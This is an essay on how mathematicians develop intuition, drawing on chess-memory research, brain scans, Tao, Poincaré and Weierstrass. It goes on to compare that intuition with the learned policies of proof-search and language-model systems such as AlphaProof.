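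Later the same student wonders whether a knight can start in one corner, visit every square exactly once and finish in the opposite corner. Each move takes the knight to a square of the other colour. The tour has 63 moves, an odd number, so it must end on a different colour from the one it started on. Opposite corners are the same colour, so the tour is impossible. Somebody who remembers the domino problem may see this in seconds. After a dozen more problems like these, many without a board or colours, the student starts by looking for something that every move must change or preserve.

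The student can also overgeneralise from the domino problem. Suppose we remove both neighbours of one corner square, and then two squares of the corner's own colour from elsewhere on the board. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. A person who has practised only on boards where counting colours settled the question will probably guess that they can.

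Mathematicians get much of this training from other people. Jiang, a researcher at the AI company Mistral, says a good teacher helps a student who is right to extract a technique that will work elsewhere, helps one who is wrong to find the mistake and its cause, and gives a hint to one who is stuck. Jiang thinks people are especially good at working out which part of a solution made it succeed or fail. They often do this in conversation, so little of it is written down.

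Failed attempts are also essential to a deeper understanding of a topic, the mathematician Terence Tao writes in *On requests for career advice*. He suggests dropping an assumption from a standard result to see what goes wrong, or trying to prove the result by an unusual method. The attempt may fail, but it shows what each method can and can't do. He also recommends knowing a stock of counterexamples, to avoid wasting time on strategies they rule out.

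Research mathematicians learn from colleagues in a similar way. The geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), wrote that one specialist can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, with gestures, sketches and sound effects. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. Someone who learns only from papers therefore misses much of what trains a specialist's judgement. *A tale of two rigours*, a LessWrong post, criticises universities for teaching this side of research mainly by giving students a supervisor and "hoping that something rubs off".

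Practice changes what people notice in a problem. In 1982 the mathematics educators Alan Schoenfeld and Douglas Herrmann asked professors and undergraduates to sort problems into groups that belonged together. The professors tended to group the problems by solution method, and the students by what the problems were about. After an intensive course in problem solving, the students' groups looked more like the professors'.

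### Chess masters and Simon's account of intuition

The best-known evidence on how experts recognise things comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With positions of about two dozen pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

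So the master's advantage was more than a better memory. Chase and Simon noticed that players put pieces back in bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds between them. The pieces within a burst were usually related, for example because one defended another or because they formed a familiar pawn structure. Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk. A master remembers a real position as a few large chunks, much as a reader remembers a sentence as words and not as letters. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

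Three players is a very small sample. Simon and Fernand Gobet later looked at many more and found that masters do have a slight advantage on random boards, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance. The large difference between real and random positions remained.

Simon concluded that intuition in general is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a situation provides a cue, the cue calls up information the expert has stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

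Mathematicians describe their own reading in similar terms. In a field he knew, Thurston might look over several paragraphs of equations, recognise them as the usual preparation for a particular idea, and find it easier to write out the details himself than to follow the paper. Tao writes that even very difficult results eventually become "efficient mental shorthand", which leaves room to learn more. But the chess experiment measured memory, and remembering a position is easier than judging it. Simon's account needs the further assumption that experts store a useful response with each pattern.

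### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

People can also feel that they recognise something when they have learned the wrong lesson. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback. Firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks generally can't, because the available cues predict so little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

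Mathematics meets the first condition very well, because a theorem stays true and a method works whenever its assumptions are met. But the signs that a statement is true can still be unreliable. For example, a board with equal numbers of black and white squares can usually be covered with dominoes, but not if a corner square has lost both its neighbors.

The speed of feedback in mathematics varies enormously. A student learns within minutes whether the answer to an exercise is right, and a researcher who tries to prove a small step often finds the gap within days. A mathematician may never learn whether a guess about an open problem was right. Pierre de Fermat claimed his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. Famous open problems also differ from the solved problems that mostly shape an expert's instincts, because the familiar methods have failed on them.

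Researchers can get some feedback while they wait. Tao recommends working first on simpler versions of a problem, which can show whether an approach is promising. If a problem seems unusually easy to solve, he advises checking whether the same method would also prove something known to be false. Such tests improve a mathematician's sense of which methods will work, long before anyone knows whether the original conjecture is true.

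A whole community of mathematicians can get too little correction. The Italian school of algebraic geometry produced brilliant results in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by relying heavily on geometric intuition. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, quoted in Harriss and Stange's *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), wrote that the school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation". Its members had plenty of experience, but they seem to have lacked a standard of proof strict enough to expose their errors promptly.

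Kahneman and Klein's conditions also suggest that expertise won't transfer far from the field where it developed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is it like to have an understanding of very advanced mathematics?* describes moving from differential geometry to logic and needing to develop new intuitions before doing any work there. This is one person's account, but it fits the prediction.

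### Four seconds in a scanner

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, measured how well mathematicians judge statements quickly, and their brain activity as they do so. They scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing in the humanities and related fields, who had taken no mathematics since school. Each person heard 72 mathematical statements from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and 18 statements about nature and history. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." After each statement, they had four seconds to think before classifying it as true, false or meaningless. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2017) called the task a rapid, intuitive judgement.

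The mathematicians classified 63% of the mathematical statements correctly and the other academics 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Most of the mathematicians' advantage came from telling meaningful statements from meaningless ones, which they did very well. They were much worse at telling true statements from false ones. Their score on this was equivalent to about 65% on a true-or-false test, where guessing gives 50%, and was not significantly better than the other academics' score.

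That is a modest result for experts, but the test was hard. Amalric and Dehaene chose facts that nobody was likely to know by heart, and every mathematician had to answer questions from all four fields, whatever their speciality. After the scan, they went through the statements again and rated how confident they had been and how far they had relied on intuition or on proof. They had done better on the statements they felt surer about (a correlation of 0.36) and slightly worse where they relied on intuition instead of explicit reasoning (−0.11). So a few steps of reasoning helped even within four seconds.

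While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in a network of areas at the front, top and lower sides of both halves of the brain. All four fields of mathematics activated this network, but general-knowledge questions didn't, even when they were harder. The network hardly overlapped with the areas that process language, but it did overlap with those that people use for simple arithmetic and recognising numerals. Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics grows out of an old, non-verbal sense of number and space. They quote Albert Einstein's remark that words "do not seem to play any part in my thought processes".

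We can't tell from the scans whether training built this network. The mathematicians' brains responded more strongly than the other group's to written formulas and less strongly to faces. Years of reading formulas could have caused this, but people with unusual brains might also be more likely to become mathematicians. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari pointed out in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that to find out, researchers would need to teach advanced mathematics to people who don't know any and see what changes.

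In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* (2026), Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues scanned children's brains three times, a year apart, from the end of preschool to second grade, while the children judged whether simple sentences were true. At five or six, the children already used much the same network for mathematical sentences as adults do. Over the next two years, several areas of the network became more selective for mathematics, mainly because tissue that already responded to it responded more strongly. Age and time at school rose together almost perfectly, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of lessons from that of growing up. Children start with a brain that is ready for mathematics, but they have to acquire any intuition about a subject such as compact groups, so Poincaré's remark that the mathematician is born, not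 made, is at best half right.

### Before and after rigour

Tao divides mathematical education into three stages in his post *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn from examples and loose explanations. In the rigorous stage, usually late in an undergraduate degree, they learn to work from precise definitions and to prove everything. In the post-rigorous stage, which usually begins late in graduate school, they return to intuitive thinking but can now turn an informal argument into a proof when they need one.

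Finding the slope of the curve y = x² shows the difference. If x changes by a tiny amount h, y changes by 2xh + h². A pre-rigorous student divides by h to get 2x + h, then drops the h because it is tiny to get 2x, but cannot say why this is allowed. A rigorous student proves that 2x + h gets as close to 2x as required once h is small enough. A post-rigorous mathematician drops the h as quickly as the beginner, but knows from experience when this is safe and could supply the proof.

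Tao thinks many students get stuck at the middle stage, where they can process mathematics only formally because they have discarded their first intuitions. He writes that rigour should "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". People at different stages also make different errors. An experienced mathematician's argument may contain several small mistakes and still be sound overall, because a sense of where the argument must lead keeps the mistakes from spreading. A student without that sense can make one sign error and follow it to a nonsensical conclusion.

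The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), compares Tao's final stage to an argument between two people. One represents intuition and proposes ideas, and the other represents rigour and objects to them. Training teaches mathematicians to raise the objections themselves. On this view, mature mathematicians' intuition is reliable partly because years of objections have rid them of their worst habits. Tao's stages fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, since proof provides the feedback that pre-rigorous intuition lacks. But the stages are a teacher's description, and nobody has tested them as Chase and Simon tested chess players.

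### Sudden ideas after long work

Sometimes intuition seems to arrive all at once. In a 1908 lecture, Poincaré described how he discovered a family of functions that he named after Lazarus Fuchs. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until some of them locked together. By morning he had shown that they did exist. Some time later, during a geological excursion, he was stepping onto a bus in Coutances when it struck him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the idea back in Caen.

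Poincaré thought that his unconscious mind kept combining ideas after he stopped working on a problem, and that it made him conscious of the combinations that appealed to his sense of beauty. He insisted that this happened only after days of hard conscious effort, and that he then had to check the result consciously. He admitted that the feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, particularly with ideas that came to him in bed.

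Jacques Hadamard, another leading French mathematician, took up the subject in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He reported that once, when a sudden noise woke him, he immediately saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on, by a route he had never tried. He followed the psychologist Graham Wallas in dividing discovery into preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. He also asked other mathematicians how they worked.

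The famous stories of sudden insight are memories of successes, and hardly anyone writes down the sudden ideas that came to nothing. Terence Tao writes that there are "remarkably few" such moments in mathematics and that they don't happen to him. He thinks mathematicians solve most problems by patiently eliminating bad approaches.

Simon suggested an explanation that doesn't depend on unconscious work. He thought a break helps because people forget their unhelpful approach to a problem but keep what they learned about it. On that account, by the time Poincaré got onto the bus, he had forgotten the approach that had been holding him up but still knew the material. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of more than a hundred experiments in 2009 and found that breaks help on average, but those experiments used short laboratory puzzles, not research problems. Both Simon's explanation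 and Poincaré's require a long period of work before the break.

### Pictures, movement and other ways of thinking

Thurston thought that mathematicians use several loosely connected mental abilities, whereas Simon wrote about recognition as if experts stored one kind of pattern. Thurston listed language, including the language of symbols; vision, the sense of space and the sense of movement; logic; intuition, association and metaphor; trained responses, like setting out a long multiplication; and the sense of process and time. He noticed that people think better about a shape if they imagine it as large enough to walk around in than if they imagine holding it. He also tried to quiet words and detailed pictures in his mind, because they could drown out a faint association.

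Hadamard described the non-verbal side of his thinking in detail. One example was Euclid's proof that there is always another prime number, applied to the primes up to 11. If these primes are multiplied together and 1 is added, any prime factor of the result must be a new prime. Hadamard saw the primes up to 11 as a confused mass, their product as a point far from it, and the product plus 1 as another point just beyond. He pictured the new prime as a place somewhere between the mass and the first point. The picture is not a proof, but it let him hold the whole argument in mind at once.

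A mathematician can have many such pictures of one idea. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols, and what a curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembered learning each of them separately and then working to reconcile it with the others. All seven agree for the smooth curves that students draw.

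### A curve with no tangent

In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a curve to the Berlin Academy on which they fail. It refutes the belief, which Poincaré blamed on our picturing lines with width, that every continuous curve has a tangent. One version of the curve is

W(x) = cos(πx) + ½ cos(13πx) + ¼ cos(13²πx) + ⅛ cos(13³πx) + …

Each wave is half as tall as the one before and has thirteen times as many ripples.

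1. The curve has no breaks. All the waves after the first m together can move it up or down by at most 2/2ᵐ, which soon becomes negligible, so W is as close as we like to a sum of finitely many smooth waves.
2. The waves get steeper. Halving the height and multiplying the ripples by 13 makes each wave 6.5 times as steep as the last.
3. Pick any point on the curve and join it by a straight line to another point at a distance of about 1/13ᵐ. The first m waves can contribute at most 0.58 × 6.5ᵐ to the slope of this line. Weierstrass showed how to choose the second point so that all the remaining waves contribute at least 0.66 × 6.5ᵐ, and the earlier waves can't cancel that.
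4. The slope is therefore at least 0.08 × 6.5ᵐ, which grows without limit as the second point moves closer. There is a suitable second point on each side, and one line slopes up while the other slopes down. So the curve has no tangent there, and the same argument works at every point.

Charles Hermite wrote in 1893 that he turned away in horror from functions without derivatives. The Viennese mathematician Hans Hahn, in a lecture published in 1933 as *The Crisis in Intuition*, argued against Immanuel Kant's view that we have a pure intuition of space that gives us knowledge that is certain. His examples included Weierstrass's curve and Giuseppe Peano's curve, which passes through every point of a square. Hahn concluded that intuition was only "force of habit rooted in psychological inertia", and that geometry should rest on logic.

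If intuition is a habit, however, people can change it. Hahn predicted that if children learned non-Euclidean geometry as early as they now learn Euclidean geometry, nobody would call it contrary to intuition. Something similar happened with curves, as students of analysis now meet Weierstrass's example early and learn to ask whether a curve is smooth before drawing a tangent. Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved in 1931 that, in a precise sense, most continuous functions have no derivative anywhere. The new picture of curves is the one given by Thurston's microscope, in which magnifying a smooth curve straightens it out but magnifying Weierstrass's reveals more ripples.

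Retrained intuition can still go wrong when the evidence is poor. Harriss and Stange describe how Benoit Mandelbrot, who did more than anyone to make such rough shapes familiar, in 1980 published an early computer image of the set now named after him. It showed small specks that seemed separate from the main body. The publisher cleaned them off the image, and Mandelbrot drew them back by hand on the copies he gave out. He was right that the specks were real, but Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved in 1982 that the whole set is connected, with the specks joined to the main body by threads too fine for the image to show.

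### Whether experience gives a separate kind of knowledge

Simon's account suggests that trained intuition is past reasoning in compressed form. An expert once worked through the steps and now needs only the result. This explains why Tao's post-rigorous mathematician can usually turn a quick judgement into a proof, and why the commenter who moved into logic had to start again.

It is more accurate to call intuition compressed experience than compressed reasoning, since reasoning is only one of the things that shape it. Children have a sense of number before they go to school. The "confused mass" that Hadamard pictured and the spaces that Thurston imagined are not abbreviated arguments. Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from his own numerical examples and from George Carr's *Synopsis*, a list of several thousand results with hardly any proofs, so he could not have built his intuition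 by compressing proofs he had never seen.

A person's experience can also point to something that nobody has yet stated. The French mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), recalls a theorem that he knew was true, and easy to prove, as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding definitions that let him state it. Platonists would say that he had glimpsed something that already existed. Bessis believes that working with symbols for long enough reshapes the brain until the objects feel real, and that this feeling gives no access to a higher realm. His story fits both explanations, because the theorem would have felt the same either way.

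Reliabilist philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable enough process, even if the believer can't give reasons. By that standard, an expert's sense that a routine statement in their own field is true may well be knowledge, though nobody has measured how reliable it is. The judgements mathematicians made in the scanner, where they scored 63%, would not be reliable enough. Mathematicians ask for a proof in either case, and a proof has the advantage that someone without the expert's experience can check it.

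The historical record suggests that intuition is unreliable where experience gives no guidance. Experience of smooth curves misled generations of mathematicians about tangents, and Ramanujan's intuition, which was very good on the kinds of formula he knew, often failed him on prime numbers. Intuition would have to be reliable in such cases to count as a separate source of knowledge in the sense Gödel wanted.

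## How a trained machine decides what to try

A mathematician with good intuition never considers most of the steps that the rules of logic allow. A computer searching for a proof has to ignore most of them too, because there are too many to try.

### Why blind search fails

Suppose a program can make 30 different moves at each step of a proof, about as many as a chess player has in a typical position, and the shortest proof takes 20 steps. There are 30²⁰ sequences of 20 moves, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A machine that tried a billion sequences a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all, roughly 800 times the age of the universe.

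Thirty moves is a simplification, because the number of possible moves is unlimited. In the Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the last line had to supply the number a + b, but a prover could have tried any other expression there.

Working forwards from the axioms is even worse. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe a program that starts with k true statements, joins every pair with the word "and", then does the same with the results, and so on. The number of statements grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, so after five rounds ten statements become about 10³² that are true but not worth knowing.

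Programmers first tried to avoid this explosion with rules of thumb. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported one such program, the Logic Theory Machine, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic (described in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) of AI systems that write formal proofs). Later programs became very good at deriving consequences and discarding redundant ones, but people still had to write the rules that guided them. A learned prover instead learns from examples which steps to favor.

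Those preferences don't have to be very good, as long as the program can try many times and has a reliable way to check whether it has succeeded. Suppose a program picks the right move with the same probability at each of the 20 steps. If it chooses at random from 30 moves, it completes the proof about once in 3.5 × 10²⁹ tries. If it picks the right move half the time, it succeeds about once in a million tries, which a computer can manage. If it is right nine times out of ten, it succeeds about once in eight tries.

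### Two guesses and a rule for combining them

In 2018 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network makes two guesses about any position. The first, called the policy, gives each possible move a probability, higher for moves that look more promising. The second, called the value, is a number that estimates how likely the position is to end in success.

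The policy narrows the search and the value shortens it. If the policy can reduce 30 moves to three plausible ones, only 3²⁰ sequences remain, about 3.5 billion. If the value is also reliable after five moves, the program can compare lines of attack without playing them to the end, and it has only 3⁵ = 243 sequences to examine before it commits to a move.

Neither guess is fully reliable, so the program corrects both as it searches. It gives each move a score and tries the move with the highest one:

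score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the estimated value of the move, averaged over the tries so far. P, the prior, is the probability that the policy assigned to the move before the search began. N counts all the tries made from this position, n counts the tries of this particular move, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The first term favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours moves that looked promising at the start or have had few tries.

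In an example with c = 1, the program has made 16 tries from a position with three moves, A, B and C, so √N = 4.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.50 |

The program tries B next. The policy rated A highest, and A has had most of the tries, but its results have been only fair. C did badly on its one try, but its score is still as high as A's because one try is weak evidence.

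Suppose the new try of B reaches a dead end and gets a value of 0. B's average falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and N rises to 17. The scores are now 0.506 for A, 0.457 for B and 0.512 for C, so the program tries C a second time. If that try goes as badly as the first, C's score drops to 0.38 and the program returns to A.

The constant c balances the two terms. With c = 0, the program would have kept choosing B as long as B's average stayed ahead, however good C was. With c = 2, it would have tried C first. For any c above zero, the second term of a neglected move keeps growing as N grows, so every move with some prior probability eventually gets another try, and a bad first guess slows the search without ruling out finding the proof.

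Unlike a move in a game, a single move in a proof can split a goal into several, which affects the value. A proof by mathematical induction, for example, needs both a first case and a general step. The move succeeds only if every part does, so one nearly hopeless part makes the whole move nearly hopeless, even if the other part is nearly certain to succeed.

AlphaZero learns its guesses from its own searches. It starts by playing against itself more or less at random. After each search, the counts n record which moves held up under examination, and a training procedure adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to those counts and its value closer to the final results. Better guesses improve the next search, which then provides better training. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, remark that AlphaZero performed best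 when it trained on its own games. After enough rounds, the network can guess immediately what once took a long search to find. Its guesses are then compressed experience, like a mathematician's trained intuition.

### AlphaProof

Researchers had paired a learned policy with proof search before DeepMind turned to mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, used a language model to propose proof steps in the formal language Metamath and a checker to verify the completed proofs. It found 23 proofs shorter than the known ones, and these were accepted into the main Metamath library.

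AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning. A position is a set of goals still to prove in Lean, a move is a line of Lean, and a win is a proof that Lean accepts. Google DeepMind announced the system in July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, and *Nature* published the full account on 12 November 2025.

The first obstacle was a shortage of practice material, because mathematicians have written vast amounts of prose but comparatively few formal proofs. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from prose into Lean. It started from about a million prose problems. According to the press summary from Nature Asia (2025), the training used 80 million formal statements.

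Some of those translations must have been wrong, but a wrong translation can still be useful for training. Omitting the condition that a number is greater than zero, for example, may make a true statement false. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and if it disproves the faulty version, Lean verifies the disproof.

For each statement, the program searches over possible steps until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Training then makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led there. Successes are rare at the start. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a single wrong step can ruin an entire proof attempt, so a program that practised only on hard problems would hardly ever learn anything. AlphaProof trained for several weeks on millions of problems of widely varying difficulty, and the easier ones prepared it for the harder ones.

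Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition were regular surroundings and plenty of practice with feedback. Training with Lean came close to ideal by that standard, because its feedback was prompt and practically never wrong.

DeepMind tested the system on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, after experts translated them by hand into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

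AlphaProof went on training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem in hand, proved as many as it could, and learned from those proofs until it could solve the original. To see how a variation might help, take the first problem of that year. It asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. An easier variation allows only whole numbers α. Nothing then needs rounding, and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. When n = 2 the sum is 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even. If α is even, the sum is n times the whole number (α/2)(n + 1), so the condition always holds. The answer to the variation is therefore the even numbers, which is also the answer to the original problem. Someone who has solved the variation has a good guess at the full answer and has already proved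 half of it. Terence Tao gives human researchers much the same advice when he recommends working on simpler versions first.

A second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The task was to show that two angles in a figure made of a triangle and two circles add up to 180°. The system's symbolic engine derives consequences from a figure, but it can't make progress if the figure lacks the right points. A language model proposes points to add, since a blind search could not try all the infinitely many points in a plane. For this problem, the model proposed a point E on one of the lines through corner B, chosen so that angle AEB is a right angle. Adding E created pairs of similar triangles, from which the result followed.

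Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. They took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, and they solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped mark the solutions, found it "very impressive" that a program could come up with one of the constructions.

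The essay *alphaproof and the imo*, in the newsletter Lemmata, was less favorable and raised the possibility that such training produced only "essentially straightforward solutions". The problems AlphaProof failed to solve seemed to need more creativity. The Nature article also acknowledged that AlphaProof had trouble with some kinds of difficult problem outside competitions. The worry was reasonable in 2024, but AI systems have since settled open problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

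### Reasoning at length in prose

Barkeshli and colleagues report that a year after AlphaProof's result, Google DeepMind's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Both were general language models that wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. This is a kind of policy in which the moves are tokens. Most such models have no separate value network or search tree. The model writes out its working, including false starts and revisions, and everything written so far becomes input for the next token. It can therefore abandon an approach partway through and begin another, but no rule such as Q + cP√N/(1 + n) determines when.

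This written working is known as a chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models of about 2022 did badly on simple word problems when they had to answer at once. When the prompt included examples with the intermediate steps written out, the score on a set of school problems rose from 16% to 47%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped with many kinds of problem. Developers later began to train models by trial and error to reason at greater length, rewarding them when the final answer was right.

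He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* why writing helps. The network has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them once to produce each token, so one pass can fit only a limited number of operations that depend on one another. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

The test case amounts to a puzzle about rotating a regular twenty-sided die, which has 60 orientations that look alike if its faces are unmarked. Given a starting orientation and a list of rotations, the task is to find the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how many there are of each type isn't enough. A model can solve the puzzle easily by writing down the orientation after each rotation.

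He and colleagues trained small networks on this puzzle. With written steps, the networks were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Networks that had learned to answer without steps could keep track of about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The researchers proved that no training method can remove this kind of limit, assuming, as complexity theorists generally do, that shallow circuits can't do everything deeper ones can.

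They also gave the puzzle in words to versions of Qwen3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest version they tested named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, no version scored above 3% for any number of rotations. People would probably do no better if they had to answer at a glance.

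Guessing the next step in a discussion among mathematicians is closer to real research. *CrowdMath* (2026) tests this with 81 multiple-choice questions drawn from online discussions of research problems. Each question gives the discussion so far and four possible next posts, three of which come from other discussions. Six leading models chose the right post between 83% and 88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of that success comes from matching topics, since a simple method that compares vocabulary scored 56%. The models' lead over that method suggests that they also recognise what sort of remark would move an argument forward. But a mathematician's next post is not necessarily a good one, so a model that predicts these posts well may not be as good at predicting what will work.

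### Answering in one pass

A language model comes closest to a snap judgement when it answers without writing out any working. Researchers can measure how good these answers are, but only with care.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model in December 2025, on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had to give a number immediately. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 90.6% when it could reason in writing first.

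Greenblatt also sorted the problems by how long a strong school competitor would need to solve them. Opus 4.5 correctly answered about half of the three-to-four-minute problems in one pass, after reading each problem five times. The solving times are the model's own estimates, so they are only rough.

It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Anyone who has seen this pattern before can apply it immediately. It gave the wrong answer when asked how many three-digit multiples of 11 read the same backwards. There are eight, from 121 to 979, and the obvious way to find them is to go through the possible first digits one at a time. This contrast is what one would expect if a single pass is better suited to recognising a pattern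 than to working through cases, though two problems are too few to prove it.

A model can also answer instantly because it remembers the answer. Greenblatt found signs of this in several well-known collections of competition problems, where Opus 4.5 scored between 80% and 90% in one pass and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A solver working out the answers would do worse on harder problems. Greenblatt therefore put together a collection from less familiar sources, and there the success rate fell smoothly with difficulty.

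Repeating the problem five times in the prompt raised the one-pass score from 45% to 51%, and so did adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300. According to He and colleagues, extra text gives the network more room to calculate in parallel but no more layers, so it can help only with the parts of a problem that don't depend on one another. Many of the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not tell whether the extra text helped with anything else.

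One-pass scores have risen as models have improved. On the same problems, with no repetition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 20% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 37%. Both were released earlier in 2025. Opus 4.5, released six months after Opus 4, scored eight percentage points higher.

More recent work has shown how easily such tests go wrong. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off. They got quick answers either by asking the model to give only the final answer or by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words.

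The two methods gave very different results, because models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt forbids it. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. On those problems, reasoning step by step improved its score by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, but by 16.0 points over the answers it was forced to give immediately. The first figure alone would suggest that the model's snap judgements were nearly as good as its reasoning. Even the second figure may make the snap judgements look better than they are, since the MATH problems have been public for years and Greenblatt's tests suggest that models have memorized many of them.

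Smaller models depend much more on written steps. He and colleagues found that open reasoning models scored between 13% and 33% on MATH-500 without written steps, 52 to 60 points lower than with them. The largest model scored best without the steps, but the number of problems that needed them hardly changed with model size.

Nobody can make the same measurement on some of the strongest current models because, as Ariel and colleagues note, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. By contrast, in September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a model that never writes any reasoning. Jev gives probabilities for a list of possible answers in one pass, and the company describes it as a "System One" model, after Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. It is intended for sorting and routing, for which one pass should be enough, so it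 isn't a test of mathematical intuition.

These figures are not comparable with the 63% that mathematicians scored in the brain scanner, because that test was easier to get right by guessing and the mathematicians had time for a few steps of reasoning. But in both experiments, reasoning improved on the immediate judgement.

### Whether to call it intuition

The argument for calling a machine's learned guesses "intuition" is that they do the same job as a mathematician's intuition and develop similarly, through practice with successes and failures. If intuition is recognition, as Simon held, then a network that recognises a promising step has intuition.

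One objection is that language models learn mostly from text, while mathematicians also draw on sight, movement and a sense of space. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still gives human scientists the advantage in physical grounding and tacit understanding of experiments.

AlphaGeometry 2 works from a symbolic description of a geometry problem, without seeing a diagram, and proposes useful points to add to the figure. Neither sight nor movement is therefore necessary for that kind of guess, even in geometry, where sight ought to matter most. A system without pictures may still make different mistakes from people because its experience is different. It would not be misled about tangents by imagining lines with width, though it could learn the same mistake from books by people who were.

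Machines also need far more examples than people do. A person who solved a problem every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would take more than four thousand years to get through 80 million statements. A student can pick up the colouring trick for dominoes from one good explanation and a dozen exercises. This suggests that people learn differently and more efficiently, although they start with a brain that evolution has prepared for number and space. Needing more examples doesn't show that a machine lacks intuition, just as a chess player who needed an unusually large number of games to become skilled is still skilled.

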